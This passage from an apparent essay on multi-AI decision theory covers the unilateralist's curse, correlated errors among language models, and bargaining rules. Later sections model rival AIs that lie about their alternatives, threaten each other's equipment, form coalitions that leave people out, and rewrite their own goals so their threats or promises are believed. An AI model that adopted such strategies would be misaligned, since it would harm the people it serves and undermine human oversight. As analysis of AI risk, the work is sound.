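Now suppose the AIs can't compare opinions at all. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, so the planet cools. All twenty want what is best for the world and none is biased, yet the group acts too often because the nation with the highest estimate decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

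In their model, an act has a true value that no agent knows. Each agent gets a reading equal to the true value plus an independent error, and it acts if the reading is positive. Let the true value be −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One agent then gets a positive reading, and wrongly acts, with probability 0.159. The chance that at least one of five does so is

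1 − (1 − 0.159)⁵ = 0.58.

Five agents can bring the risk back down to 16 per cent if each one acts only on a reading above about 0.83. This higher threshold seldom prevents an act whose true value is +1. At least one of the five agents performs it 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a single agent acting on any positive reading. The five do better because only one of their readings has to pass the threshold.

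But the others have to be cautious too. If one AI raises its threshold to 0.83 and the other four still act on any positive reading, the risk falls only from 58 to 52 per cent.

The best threshold also depends on how common good acts are. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, choose the threshold T that maximises the average of

V × [1 − F(T − V)^N],

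where V is the true value, N is the number of agents and F(T − V) is the probability that one agent's reading falls below T. The expression in brackets is the chance that somebody acts. If true values themselves follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

These figures follow from the fact that an agent's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts. The agent should therefore estimate the act's value from its own reading and the assumption that everyone else's reading was too low for them to act. Suppose an AI's reading is 0.3. If it is the only AI, it should average that equally with the prior expectation of 0, expect a value of 0.15, and act. If there is one other AI and its reading was −0.8, the expected value is (0 + 0.3 − 0.8)/3, or about −0.17. The first AI can allow for this without seeing the other's reading, as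 long as it knows how many others could act and roughly how they decide.

### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: an agent that is acting for the common good and can act alone should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias toward acting. It can raise its threshold for acting, share data and reasoning with the others before anyone acts, or leave the decision to a vote or to one member. They say an agent that loses a vote should "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that it accepts the result but doesn't have to change its mind.

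When five agents make independent errors, choosing one at random to decide for everybody gives the same result as having only one agent.

| How the agents decide | Harmful act (value −1) goes ahead | Good act (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides for all | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Each acts on any positive reading | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| Each acts only above 0.83 | 15.9% | 98.5% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
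| Pool all readings and act on the average | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Pooling does best at avoiding harmful acts because it uses every reading in full, while a vote records only whether each reading was positive. But pooling requires the most communication and trust. Agents may not know who else could act, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as with the design of a weapon. The threshold gets most of the benefit without any communication.

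A vote also requires deciding who can vote. If only those able to act can vote, the vote may exclude agents that never developed the ability because they thought the act harmful. It also excludes everyone else the act would affect. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group of five nations in which one wants to vote but intends to act whatever the result. They suggest that the others might fairly exclude it. Such an agent seems quite likely among rival AIs, and excluding it from the vote wouldn't stop it from acting.

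The same problem arises in reverse when any one agent can block something. One permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the others support, and a single AI might similarly block a treaty that would have benefited all the AIs. In these cases, a cautious AI should be more reluctant to use its veto.

### When conformity blocks good acts

The main objection is that some of the best acts in history were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and accept that conformity might not have made history go better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, centres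 its argument against them on that concession.

They reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the vote in Ellsberg's case could have included outsiders who would have favoured the leak. They also point out that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought it back towards the right level. This last reply is partly persuasive, but it means that an AI can't tell how cautious to be from the number of agents alone. It also has to know whether laws, habits or fear of retaliation already deter the others. For example, if five AIs each face severe punishment for sabotage, they may carry out too little of it.

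*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that people wrongly apply the unilateralist's curse to all agents. Agents that know they are fallible and allow for it don't fall into the curse in the same way. The threshold calculation supports this, provided the agents know how many others could act and how accurate they are.

The model also assumes that the act has the same value for everyone, which is a more serious limit when the AIs are rivals. If destroying a data centre is worth −1 to four AIs and +5 to a fifth, the fifth isn't making a mistake when it attacks. The others' decision to abstain gives it no reason to doubt its estimate of what the attack is worth to it, and being more cautious about its own accuracy would not protect the other four. The curse is a reason for restraint only to the extent that the AIs' goals overlap.

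### Opinions that share their errors

All the calculations so far assumed that the AIs' errors are independent. AIs that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, in which case a hundred opinions can be worth little more than one.

Suppose n opinions are equally reliable, each with error variance v, and the correlation between any two errors is r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the average opinion is

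(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r),

a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies to votes among language models. The average of m independent opinions would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal shows that the n opinions are worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten opinions at r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which in this case is 2.

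Majority votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each AI as having a hidden score that determines whether it answers correctly, and these scores are correlated. If every AI is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation between scores is 0.5, even a very large vote will be wrong about 12 per cent of the time. With no correlation, a large enough vote would almost never be wrong.

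Correlated errors also reduce the unilateralist's curse, but they make voting less effective against it. If the five agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one wrongly acts falls from 58 to 41 per cent, because they tend to be wrong on the same occasions. But the chance that a majority approves the harmful act rises from 3 to 11 per cent. If they all made exactly the same error, acting alone and voting would both fail 16 per cent of the time, so voting would not help.

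### How alike language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It compares the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question from the first leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

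Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to agree more. So did more accurate models, even when Kim and colleagues controlled for those shared features. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, though, because a question may have one very tempting wrong answer that two separate reasoners could both choose. This makes it hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from similar training. The cause matters less to an AI deciding how far to trust a majority, because the majority is wrong either way.

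The researchers also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random and independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of this gap is justified, since good judges should agree about weak applicants. But an applicant whom one firm's model underrates can't count on the other 19 firms to correct the mistake.

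Accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for this. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. They will therefore match on 82 per cent by chance, and only agreement beyond that suggests similarity. The measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

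If that trend continued, it would be bad news for groups of superintelligences. But some of it may come from the tests. As models improve, a growing share of the questions they still miss will have misleading wording or a wrong answer key, and good models would "fail" those in the same way.

### Whether groups beat their best member

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for effective opinions to nine models from seven developers. In the main task, the models decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine opinions worth 2.18 independent ones. Five of the models were already worth 1.96.

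The nine models were all wrong on 51 of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time. An AI that finds eight others agreeing with it therefore has much less reason for confidence than it would if they were independent.

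Kohli repeated the test on a second set of statements and on a task of choosing the better of two explanations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) made the same comparison with 15 models answering legal questions.

| Task | Number of models | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Statements, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
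| Choosing an explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The vote never clearly beat the best model and lost to it three times. On the legal test, at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

However, an AI may not know which model is best. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was best on the first set of statements, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine models averaged 67.5 per cent on the first set, so the vote, at 72.0 per cent, did better than a typical member. An AI should usually keep its own answer if it has good evidence that it is the most accurate in the group. Otherwise it should go with the majority, even if the majority's errors are correlated.

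The human answers in the first three tests are also only majority opinions, often about ambiguous sentences. But the human annotators were more independent than the models. Their effective numbers in those tests were 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the models. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody has shown that the same correlations hold for newer ones.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports an even lower figure, with five models worth 1.6 independent evaluations and their votes correlated at about 0.52. The calculation compares how much the number of "yes" votes varied between software packages with how much it would vary if the votes were independent. The result probably understates the value of the group, because votes also vary together when the models correctly recognise the same packages, and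 only shared errors make extra opinions redundant.

### What correlation does to an AI's own weight

We can now correct the earlier weights, 0.8 with one peer and 0.5 with four, for correlated errors. The AI's own error variance stays at 1 and each peer's at 4, but we now assume that the correlation between any two errors, including the AI's own, is 0.39, the figure from the test of nine models. This is only an illustration, because those models gave right-or-wrong answers rather than numerical estimates.

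| Number of peers | Own weight, independent errors | Own weight, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.78 |

When an AI's estimate has error variance 1 and each peer's has variance 4, the weight the AI should give its own estimate depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors are all independent, that weight falls towards zero as the number of peers grows. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.39, it should stay at or above 78 per cent however many peers there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a peer's estimate would be no better than the AI's own with noise added, so it should get no weight. Correlation has the opposite effect on an AI that is less accurate than its peers. An AI with error variance 4 and one peer with variance 1 should give its own estimate 20 per cent of the weight if their errors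 are independent, but only 6 per cent if the correlation is 0.39.

An AI that gives its own opinion more weight has no reason to be more confident in it. Consulting unlimited independent peers would reduce its error variance from 1 to 0, but consulting unlimited peers with a correlation of 0.39 would reduce it only to 0.95. In the second case, the AI should rely mostly on its own opinion because the others add little information, and it should remain about as unsure as it was before consulting them.

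Giving better judges more weight doesn't solve this. Kohli tried established methods of doing so, and even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the group's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Different evidence might help more. Every test described here gave all the models the same question and the same information, whereas AIs in the world would have different sensors, experiments and customers. A second copy of a model may add little when both copies answer the same exam, but if they have inspected different data centres, each will have information that the other lacks.

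An AI would then do better to ask its peers for their observations than for their conclusions, as in the example of the two coins. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* similarly recommends examining the reasoning behind answers instead of only counting the answers. Asking for evidence also gives some protection against rivals that lie, because an AI can check a mathematical proof or repeat an experiment without trusting the source, but can't check a bare opinion in the same way.

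## How much weight each AI's goals get in a bargain

AIs that pool their evidence may agree about how well a reactor works and still disagree about who should have its electricity. A singleton has no such dispute, because its own goals get all the weight in its decisions. AIs with rivals may have to bargain, with each agreeing to act partly for the others' goals. Each AI keeps its own goals, and the bargain sets how much weight they get in joint decisions. That weight depends largely on what each AI could get without a deal.

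Economists use the term "disagreement point" for what each side gets if there is no deal. For two equally strong AIs competing for a resource worth 900, it might be the 225 that each would net from the contest described earlier, and neither would accept a deal that gave it less.

### Dividing what a deal saves

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He treated the units of each one's utility as arbitrary, so multiplying all of A's utilities by ten shouldn't change the deal. He then set three further conditions, or axioms:

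- Efficiency: the bargainers never choose an agreement if another would make them both better off.
- Symmetry: if their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Independence: if they lose some options that they wouldn't have chosen anyway, they make the same agreement as before.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all of these conditions. The bargainers choose the agreement that maximises

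(A's utility − A's disagreement payoff) × (B's utility − B's disagreement payoff).

To prove this, we set both disagreement payoffs to 0 and choose units so that the agreement with the largest product of payoffs gives each party 1. No available agreement can then have a total payoff above 2, because mixing a little of it with the first agreement would produce a larger product. Next, we add enough options to make the situation symmetric, but none with a total above 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the bargainers to choose 1 each. By independence, removing the added options doesn't change their choice, so 1 each is also the solution to the original problem.

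Suppose A and B can divide a prize worth 1. Without a deal, A would get 0.5 and B would get 0.1, and the other 0.4 would go to waste. Nash's rule gives each AI what it would get without a deal plus half of the 0.4 that the deal saves, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. This split maximizes the product of their gains, which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A split of 0.6 and 0.4 would give only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

With a third AI and disagreement payoffs of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the deal again saves 0.4. Each AI gains a third of that, so the shares are about 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23. This assumes that a deal needs all three to agree. If two can go ahead without the third, the result also depends on which coalitions could form, as in the earlier examples with Shapley values. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) notes that Nash's axioms extend to any number of parties, but that economists have no standard model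 of how several parties, each acting for itself, would arrive at the result.

In Rasmusen's own model, each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that talks break down. The only equilibrium is an equal split, unless one party dislikes risk more than the other, in which case it gets less. Nash's rule also gives less to the party that dislikes risk more. Suppose A's utility equals its share of the prize, B's is the square root of its share, and both get nothing without a deal. The product of their utilities is largest when A gets two thirds and B gets one third. We saw earlier that an AI with proportional utility, like A, is the kind most willing to gamble on an attack. Under Nash's rule, it also gets more from a peaceful deal.

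### Improving the alternative to a deal

When two AIs with proportional utility divide a prize worth 1, Nash's rule gives A a share of

(1 + A's disagreement payoff − B's disagreement payoff)/2.

A singleton is the extreme case of a strong bargainer. If A could take everything by itself, its disagreement payoff would be 1 and B's would be 0, so A's share would be 1.

The formula also gives A a reason to make B's alternative worse, even if doing so worsens its own. Suppose A threatens to destroy some of B's equipment if there is no deal. Carrying out the threat would lower B's disagreement payoff from 0.1 to 0 and A's from 0.5 to 0.45. If B believes the threat, A's share rises from 0.7 to 0.725. Nash's original paper excludes such moves by assuming that neither party can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to include threats.

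An AI might also lie about what it could get without a deal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Andrew Critch, 2017) lists this among the problems a practical negotiation system would have to solve. If A convinces B that it could get 0.6 alone instead of 0.5, its share rises to 0.75. But if A claims 0.95 and B could get 0.1 alone, B will think no deal could satisfy them both, and they may lose the 0.4 that a deal would have saved.

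### A rival rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence axiom with a requirement that if new options let B get more at every level of utility that A might demand, B must not end up with less. They showed that the resulting four axioms also lead to exactly one rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

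In the example with disagreement payoffs of 0.5 and 0.1, each AI could gain at most 0.4, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The two rules differ when one AI could gain more than the other. Suppose A can use at most half of the prize, B can use all of it, and both get nothing without a deal. Nash's rule gives each of them half, because A's limit only removes options that the AIs wouldn't have chosen anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A one third and B two thirds, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum.

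Nash's rule can also make an AI worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose A and B can each get a utility of 0.75, or either can get 1 while the other gets nothing, and they can choose between these outcomes by lottery. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give them 0.75 each. A new technology then allows an agreement that gives A 1 and B 0.7. Whatever A demands, B can now get at least as much as before. But Nash's rule selects the new agreement, which lowers B's utility to 0.7, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them about 0.77. If B expected to bargain by Nash's rule, it would have a reason to hide the technology.

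Nothing forces AIs to follow either rule, and rational AIs could disagree about which to use. In the example where A can use only half of the prize, A would argue for Nash's rule and B for the other, so they would first have to bargain over the rule.

### Less weight without less utility

An AI can share control without losing much. Suppose A and B divide a stock of energy and a stock of matter. A values all the energy at 0.8 and all the matter at 0.2, and B's values are the reverse, so each would get 1 from having everything. If they split both stocks evenly, each gets 0.5, but if A takes all the energy and B takes all the matter, each gets 0.8. A fight that gave A a 70 per cent chance of everything and otherwise nothing would be worth only 0.7 to it, so even an AI that strong should prefer the trade.

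An AI's weight is separate from its utility. Suppose A and B have a joint goal that gives A's utility a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w. Giving the energy to A adds 0.8w to the joint goal, and giving it to B adds 0.2(1 − w), so A gets the energy if w is above 0.2. By the same reasoning, A also gets the matter if w is above 0.8.

| A's weight, w | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
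| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Above 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

A would lose nothing if its weight fell from 0.5 to 0.21, but it would lose everything if its weight fell to 0.19. If both AIs valued energy at 0.8 and matter at 0.2, they would gain nothing by trading, and whichever had slightly more weight would get both resources. AIs that want similar things would therefore do better to agree on shares of the resources rather than on weights, because a tiny change in the weights could leave one of them with nothing.

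### A joint goal as a weighted sum

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason why a joint goal should be a weighted sum. His aggregation theorem assumes that each member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group as a whole does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that, under these assumptions, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

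The same form appears when AIs look for a Pareto-optimal policy, one they can't improve for any of them without making another worse off. If the AIs can choose between policies by lottery, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. But the theory doesn't determine the weights. As Critch points out, a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, although no one would expect the other party to agree to it.

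Bargaining can determine the weight each party's goals get. In an example from Nash's 1950 paper, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises from 12 to 24 and Jack's from 6 to 11. A machine that maximised 5 times Bill's utility plus 12 times Jack's would divide the objects the same way. It would even give Jack the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, because 12 × 1 is more than 5 × 2.

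These weights are inversely proportional to the gains, so Jack, who gains 5, has a larger weight than Bill, who gains 12. The weights also depend on the units of utility. If Bill multiplied all his utilities by ten, Nash's rule would lead to the same exchange, but his weight would be a tenth as large. An AI therefore can't get a better deal under this rule by reporting that everything matters enormously to it. We also learn little from comparing two AIs' weights unless we know how they measured their utilities.

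### When beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a cake to show what goes wrong when they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split the cake equally between them or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

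They could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which gives each of them 20. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of getting the whole cake this way, so they each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefer this bet to the even split.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Once it has seen the cake, the colour no longer affects how much anyone will enjoy it, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, and splits it equally if her weight is between the two. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it is indifferent between two of these choices and could choose between them by colour, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

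Some theorists think that this kind of agreement should carry no moral weight. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, and they can't both be right. If their chances are in fact equal, the duel has an expected value of −2 for each of them. Philippe Mongin (2016) calls such cases "spurious unanimity" and argues that society shouldn't be bound by them.

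Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply Harsanyi's condition only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of theirs. If Alice and Bob count equally, the group gives the cake a 50 per cent chance of being red. The bet is then worth only 15 to each of them, so the group should cut the cake in half. Aggregation remains difficult when agents hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even if all the agents have the same range, a variant of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting their tastes.

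Rival AIs may not care what an impartial society would endorse. Each will sign a deal if it expects more from that deal than from the alternatives, and both Alice and Bob expect more from the bet. But the bet doesn't increase the amount of cake, and although they expect 54 units of utility between them, they will get 30. Cutting the cake would certainly have given them 40. An outside observer who cared about both would advise them to compare evidence first.

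### Weights that follow predictions

Critch and Russell worked out what form a Pareto-optimal joint policy must take when the parties' beliefs differ. After each observation, the policy should maximise

A's starting weight × the probability A gave to what has been observed × A's expected utility

plus the same product for B. It should use A's own beliefs to calculate A's expected utility, and B's beliefs to calculate B's. An AI that predicts events well therefore gains influence over what the joint policy pursues, as well as over what it expects to happen.

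To see why, imagine that someone tosses a coin before anything happens. If it lands heads, the world works as A believes and only A's goals count. If it lands tails, the world works as B believes and only B's goals count. Maximising the weighted sum is then the same as maximising expected utility, with the starting weights as the probabilities of heads and tails. An observation that A thought more likely than B did is evidence of heads, so Bayes' rule increases A's weight. The mathematics is the same without a real coin, and it doesn't require either AI to think that good predictors have better goals.

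Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives each of three independent events a probability of 0.8 while B gives each 0.4. If all three happen, A's weight is multiplied by 0.8³ = 0.512 and B's by 0.4³ = 0.064, so A's goals count for 8 times as much as B's. If an event doesn't happen, B gains weight relative to A, because B gave that outcome a probability of 0.6 and A gave it only 0.2.

We can combine this with the example of energy and matter. The AIs divide the resources after the events, and an AI gets everything if its weight is more than four times the other's.

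| Events that happen | A's weight to B's | Who gets the resources | Probability, according to A | Probability, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 | A gets everything | 51.2% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 4 to 3 | A gets energy, B gets matter | 38.4% | 28.8% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | B gets everything | 9.6% | 43.2% |
| 0 | 1 to 27 | B gets everything | 0.8% | 21.6% |

With fixed equal weights, each AI would be certain to get 0.8. With shifting weights, A expects 0.512 × 1 + 0.384 × 0.8, or about 0.82, and B expects about 0.88 by its own beliefs. Both therefore prefer the shifting weights, although each risks getting nothing.

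Critch and Russell were writing about people, companies or states that share one AI, but their result also applies to AIs that design a joint successor. It assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Rational AIs with a common prior would come to agree, as Aumann's theorem shows, and their weights would then stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

If B has evidence that A lacks, A should try to learn it before betting against B. Critch suggests that A might trade some of its weight for that evidence. In the energy and matter example, A could give up more than half of its weight this way without losing any utility, as long as the weights stayed fixed afterwards.

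### Whether the loser would keep the deal

If all three events happen, B is due to get nothing. It agreed to this when it thought the chance was 6.4 per cent, but that agreement gives it no reason to hand over the matter now. If B could get a utility of 0.3 by itself, it would do better to break the deal. Critch and Russell acknowledge the problem, saying that such contracts could help negotiations provided the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. An AI that could bind itself in advance might accept the risk of getting nothing, but otherwise the deal has to be worth keeping for the loser too.

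The AIs could limit their bet. Suppose either could still get 0.3 by leaving the deal after the events. They could then agree that the loser will receive at least 0.3. If A wins, it gives B three eighths of the matter, which is worth 0.3 to B but only 0.075 to A, so A gets 0.925. With the same guarantee if B wins, A expects about 0.81 from the deal and B about 0.85. Both still expect more than the 0.8 they would get with fixed weights, and the loser no longer gains by leaving.

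The guarantee would have to grow if the loser's alternative improved. If that alternative were worth 0.8, the loser would have to get all of the resource it values most, which would leave nothing to bet. The winner's alternative also matters, because an AI that has just gained eight times as much weight may be able to take the rest by force.

### What weak parties get

Nash's rule can look generous to weak parties. Suppose that without a deal, two AIs would get 0.4 each and people would get nothing, while a deal among all three would raise the total to 1. The rule splits the extra 0.2 equally, so each party gains about 0.067, and people end up with about 7 per cent of the total.

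But this depends on the AIs needing people's consent. If the two AIs can get the full total of 1 by agreeing with each other, each gets 0.5 without people and only 0.467 with them. They will then leave people out, unless they care about people or people contribute something. If including people raises the total from 1 to 1.03, the AIs lose nothing by giving people as much as 0.03. People who own land, know something useful or have a comparative advantage in some work may be able to contribute that much, as long as the AIs can't just take it from them.

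People might do better if some AIs bargained for them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make this case with the earlier thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. They argue that humanity could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned. Even without a critical mass, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

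If the aligned AIs end up with a tenth of all resources and use them for people, people's expected share is the same as with a singleton that has a 10 per cent chance of giving them everything, but the risk is lower. If people's utility is the square root of their share, a certain tenth is worth 0.32 and a one-in-ten chance of everything is worth 0.1. People probably value resources in roughly this way, since a small fraction of what a superintelligence could control would be enough for everyone to live well. This is a good reason to prefer many AIs, if the aligned ones exist and keep their share.

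There may be no aligned AIs. If each of 20 AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. But if similar training makes them either all aligned or all misaligned, the probability is still 10 per cent. If we think these two cases are equally likely, the probability is 49 per cent, and adding more AIs can never raise it above 55 per cent.

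Aligned AIs may also fail to keep their share. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, one of them is aligned, and any six can take control. Each member gets a tenth in a coalition of all ten but a sixth in a coalition of six, so six of them have a reason to exclude the other four, which could easily include the aligned AI.

It does have one advantage if people need little. Suppose it offers to join a six-member coalition for 2 per cent of everything. The other five members then get 19.6 per cent each instead of 16.7, so they should prefer it to a partner that wants an equal share. But once the coalition has control, the others may no longer need it, and it could not hold them to the 2 per cent unless something enforced the agreement.

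Many AIs could also go to war with each other, which a singleton could not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could die as civilian casualties of a long war between AIs, even if many of those AIs were aligned. Suppose that people survive under a singleton only if it is aligned, which has a 10 per cent chance, and that with many AIs they have a 60 per cent chance of surviving without a war. If a war would kill everyone, people should still prefer many AIs unless the chance of war is above five in six. But if all the AIs share the same alignment failures and people's chance of surviving without a war is only 10 per cent, any risk of war makes many AIs the worse choice.

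## When an AI would change its own goals to win trust

The aligned AI that joined a coalition for 2 per cent of everything could not enforce the deal, but its partners would have kept their word anyway if they had wanted it to have its share. An AI that can edit its own software might make its promises believable by rewriting its goals so that it wants to keep its word, and letting the others see the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI with powerful rivals will often have a reason to do this.

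### Why an AI usually keeps its goals

Suppose an AI that values only paperclips considers switching its goal to thumbtacks. It expects to make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 5 if it switches. It hasn't switched yet, so it compares the options by counting only paperclips, and it keeps its goal. Theorists call this tendency goal-content integrity, and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists it with self-protection and resource acquisition among the aims that would help an agent achieve almost any goal.

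Philosophers dispute how strong the tendency to preserve goals is. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality about means doesn't forbid an AI from abandoning a goal, because an AI that does so isn't failing to take a required means to any goal it still has. This could be true even if keeping a goal is usually the best way to achieve it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Gallow thinks the standard argument for instrumental convergence is weaker than its supporters claim, but still finds that agents would have some bias towards preserving their desires.

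In the expected-utility model, an AI judges a change to its goals as it would any other action, by the goals it has when it chooses. An AI that wants paperclips will therefore change its goals if, and only if, it expects the change to lead to more paperclips.

### When a change pays

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AI promises to reward a person called Alice if she helps it. Suppose her help is worth 10 to the AI and giving the reward reduces its payoff by 4. Once she has helped, the AI gets 6 if it keeps its promise and 10 if it doesn't, so it will break the promise. Alice can work this out, so she refuses to help and the AI gets nothing.

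Now suppose the AI first rewrites its utility function to subtract 5 whenever it breaks a promise, and shows Alice the result. Breaking the promise is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, while keeping it is still worth 6. Alice helps, the AI pays her, and it ends up with 6, which is better than nothing by both its old goals and its new ones.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they think account for most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

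- The AI expects the change to leave it better off, as measured by its old utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They think the expected gain is probably both necessary and sufficient, but that an AI will rarely expect to gain unless the other two conditions also hold.

One objection is that no AI could expect such a gain. Let U be the old utility function and π the best behaviour according to U. Let U′ be the new function and π′ the best behaviour according to U′. If π′ scores higher than π according to U, then π wasn't the best behaviour after all, and it seems the AI should just adopt π′ and keep U.

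Changing U is part of π′. Others respond to the AI's goals as well as to its behaviour, so the AI can't get the same response if it keeps its old goals. Alice helps only because she can see that the AI will want to pay her later. An AI that kept U and merely intended to pay would change its mind once it had her help. Miller and colleagues also imagine a villain who can scan minds and will shoot anyone who doesn't adopt a particular utility function, so a change in outward behaviour alone wouldn't satisfy him.

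An AI might change its goals to make its threats believable as well as its promises, for example by making itself want revenge. It might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. In a negotiation over 100 dollars, an AI that would hate to receive less than 80 will probably get 80, although two such AIs negotiating with each other would get nothing. An AI that wants green paperclips might even make itself hate them, so that future enemies produce them out of spite.

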